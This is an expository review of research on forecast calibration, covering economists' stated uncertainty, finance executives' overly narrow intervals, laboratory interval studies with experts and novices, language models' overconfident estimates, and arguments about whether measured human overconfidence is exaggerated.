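### Does stated uncertainty predict the size of errors?

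The economists disagree widely about how uncertain the future is. For the next year's growth, some state a standard deviation below one percentage point and others often state more than two. If these differences reflect real knowledge, the economists who state more uncertainty should make larger errors. Bassetti and colleagues tested this with a regression:

ln(size of error) = a + b × ln(stated standard deviation) + remainder

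If b is 1, errors are twice as large when the stated standard deviation doubles, and if b is 0, the size of the error is unrelated to the stated uncertainty. An economist who always states half the right standard deviation changes only a, so this test is largely separate from the variance ratio. But a large constant bias would pull b towards zero, because it makes errors large whatever the stated uncertainty.

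*Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) reports that b was close to zero for growth at horizons longer than five quarters, which means that the stated standard deviation had almost no relation to the size of the errors. For inflation at long horizons, b was between about 0.2 and 0.5, so errors were only 15% to 41% larger when the stated standard deviation doubled. At three quarters or less, the estimates for both quantities were compatible with 1, which would mean that errors grew in proportion to the stated standard deviation.

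The researchers found that, among economists forecasting growth at the same date, those who stated more uncertainty at long horizons were not detectably less accurate. Changes in an economist's stated uncertainty over time also did not predict the size of their errors more than a year ahead. The economists' average uncertainty about growth did not rise before recessions, except for the pandemic recession.

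Noise in the estimated standard deviations could have pushed b towards zero, just as noise in forecasts flattens a Mincer–Zarnowitz slope. To check, Bassetti and colleagues gave less weight to economists whose uncertainty was hard to estimate, and the results were nearly identical.

Even at short horizons, the economists' separate point forecasts had smaller squared errors than the means of their own stated distributions. The mean of a well-constructed distribution should do at least as well as any other forecast based on the same information, so the distributions were flawed, and the economists may have put more care into their point forecasts.

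### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Chief financial officers show a much larger gap between stated and actual uncertainty. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns over ten years. The officers' 80% intervals contained the outcome 36% of the time. If the errors were normally distributed and centred on zero, the intervals would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain 80% of outcomes.

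*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) examined 14,800 one-year forecasts of the S&P 500 share index that executives made over 12 years. The executives' intervals were far too narrow, and a constant bias does not explain this, because the forecasts were unbiased on average. After an outcome fell outside an interval, the executives widened the next one considerably, but still not enough.

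These executives all forecast the same index over at most 12 years, so it helps to have a benchmark that does not depend on how the market moved in those years.

*The decrease in confidence with forecast extremity* (Sonsino and Roth, 2025) compares executives' uncertainty with the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply. Assuming that the executives weighed gains and losses as prospect theory describes, even those who expected high returns acted as if volatility were less than half the VIX. The VIX is usually somewhat higher than the volatility that follows, but not nearly twice as high.

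Sonsino and Roth mainly studied how confidence varies with the forecast. In a large panel of finance chiefs and in four experiments, people gave wider intervals when they expected large gains or losses than when they expected returns near zero. Their intervals also became more lopsided as the forecasts became more extreme, but this did not account for the extra width. The wider intervals offset only part of the over-confidence.

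In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) paid more than 6,000 US firms for accurate forecasts of their own sales and found bias and over-confidence, particularly in smaller firms. Because each firm forecast a separate outcome, one unlucky year in the stock market cannot explain the result, though a general economic shock could still affect many firms at once.

### Intervals in the laboratory

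Most laboratory studies ask people for intervals around facts they do not know exactly, such as the population of a city. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that people's 90% intervals typically contain the truth 30% to 60% of the time.

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether expertise helps. They gave the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other. Some questions asked for percentages, and others asked for quantities such as the number of students enrolled. A separate group of 136 students then predicted the results for the percentage questions:

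| 90% intervals | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages: intervals that contained the truth | 44% | 41% |
| Quantities: intervals that contained the truth | 43% | 36% |
| Percentages: what other students expected | 75% | 48% |

On the percentage questions, experts and novices did not differ significantly. The experts' intervals were closer to the truth but also narrower, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. If a novice misses by 20 with an interval 20 wide, and an expert misses by 10 with an interval 10 wide, neither interval contains the truth, but the expert's answer is more useful.

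Experts did somewhat better on the quantity questions. The answers to the technology questions averaged over 27 billion, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that students struggled to make their intervals wide enough for numbers that large. They expect that experts and novices will usually be about equally over-confident. This fits an earlier study of exchange rates by Önkal and colleagues, in which both groups' 90% intervals contained the rate between 40% and 56% of the time.

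Language models also give intervals that are too narrow. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked eleven models for 95% intervals around population statistics, such as the prevalence of health conditions and labour market figures. Depending on the model, the intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but extra reasoning did not consistently help. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on questions that call for rough numerical estimates. The models' 99% intervals contained the true value 65% of the time on average. Adjusting the intervals with conformal prediction raised this to 99% and reduced the average interval score by 54%. These figures do not show whether models are more over-confident than people, because the human studies used different questions and confidence levels.

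### Chance events with known odds

People can also state distributions that look too wide. Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) asked people about chance devices whose true odds the researchers knew, such as a Galton board, in which a ball bounces down through rows of pegs into one of several bins. Soll and colleagues report that participants spread their probabilities more widely than the true odds, yet gave confidence intervals that were too narrow.

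These findings are compatible because people face two kinds of uncertainty. The outcome varies, and they do not know exactly how it varies. Suppose commuting times in a city have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and someone's estimate of the average time is typically wrong by another 10 minutes. The right standard deviation for that person to state is:

√(10² + 10²) = 14.1 minutes

If the person states 12, the distribution is wider than the true spread of commuting times but too narrow given how little the person knows. An 80% interval would contain a randomly chosen commuter's time in about 72% of cases.

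Soll and colleagues tested this explanation with everyday quantities, including commuting times, incomes and temperatures in US cities. In their first experiment, 594 people gave probabilities for a set of ranges. Their distributions were on average slightly narrower than the real ones, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

Some participants also learned the true median, which helped them centre their distributions. They did not make the distributions any narrower, so they were less over-confident than the others only because they were more accurate.

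Another experiment, with 960 people, divided each quantity into five categories. One group estimated how common the most common category was, without having to identify it. Another group chose the category they thought most common, then estimated the chance that a random case would be in it:

| Question | Average answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the population is in the most common category, whichever it is? | 42% | 41% |
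| What is the chance that a random case is in the category you chose? | 41% | 28% |

People judged the spread of the real quantities well, but on average they did not allow for the chance that they had chosen the wrong category. Those who felt less sure of their choice did give lower probabilities, but people seem to have treated feeling sure as a reason to raise the probability. Even someone certain of having chosen the right category should give only the same probability as the first group.

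### Is human over-confidence overstated?

Some researchers argue that studies of intervals exaggerate over-confidence because people try to be informative as well as correct. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of two estimates of a house's selling price, one of $480,000 to $520,000 and another of $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, many people would still prefer the first estimate, although only the second contains the price. When a researcher asks for a 90% interval, people may give the kind of narrow, informative range they would give in conversation.

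Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people for 80% intervals in two ways. When people gave a range directly, it contained the truth 39% of the time. When they separately gave a number they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high, the resulting range contained the truth 57% of the time. Both methods should produce the same interval, but only asking for a range directly invites people to give a neat, narrow one.

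People also barely change the width of their intervals when researchers ask for a different confidence level. In one experiment, 99% intervals were not detectably wider than 75% intervals. For a normal distribution, they should be more than twice as wide.

People do not fully believe their own 90% intervals. When researchers asked people for ten such intervals and then asked how many contained the true value, the average answer was about six. If five actually did, people overestimated their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, whereas comparing the five correct intervals with the stated 90% would suggest 40.

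The choice of questions can also inflate measured over-confidence. A quiz with many trick questions will make people look over-confident even if what they know normally leads them to the right answer.

These arguments explain part of the effect, but some over-confidence remains after researchers address them. With Soll and Klayman's better method, intervals that should have contained the true value 80% of the time still contained it only 57% of the time. Soll and colleagues selected cities at random to avoid trick questions, asked for the probabilities of fixed ranges so that nobody had to choose an interval's width, and paid people more for accurate probabilities. Participants were still over-confident by 10 to 13 percentage points in the two experiments described above. That is much less than the gap in typical interval studies, although the measures are not directly comparable.

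Misunderstanding the stated confidence level also doesn't fully explain overconfidence. McKenzie and colleagues told participants to expect about four misses in 40 questions, but the participants had about 24.

Training may help people judge their uncertainty. McKenzie and colleagues describe a study of professional auditors whose 98% intervals contained the correct account balance 93% of the time, and whose 50% and 80% intervals were too wide. The auditors had received detailed training in stating probabilities and could revise their answers, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

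Narrow intervals can mislead the people who use them, whatever the cause. McKenzie and colleagues describe a large US manufacturer that planned a factory's capacity from its marketing staff's projected range of sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand. The marketing staff may have meant to give a helpful guess, but the planners needed a range that allowed for unlikely outcomes.
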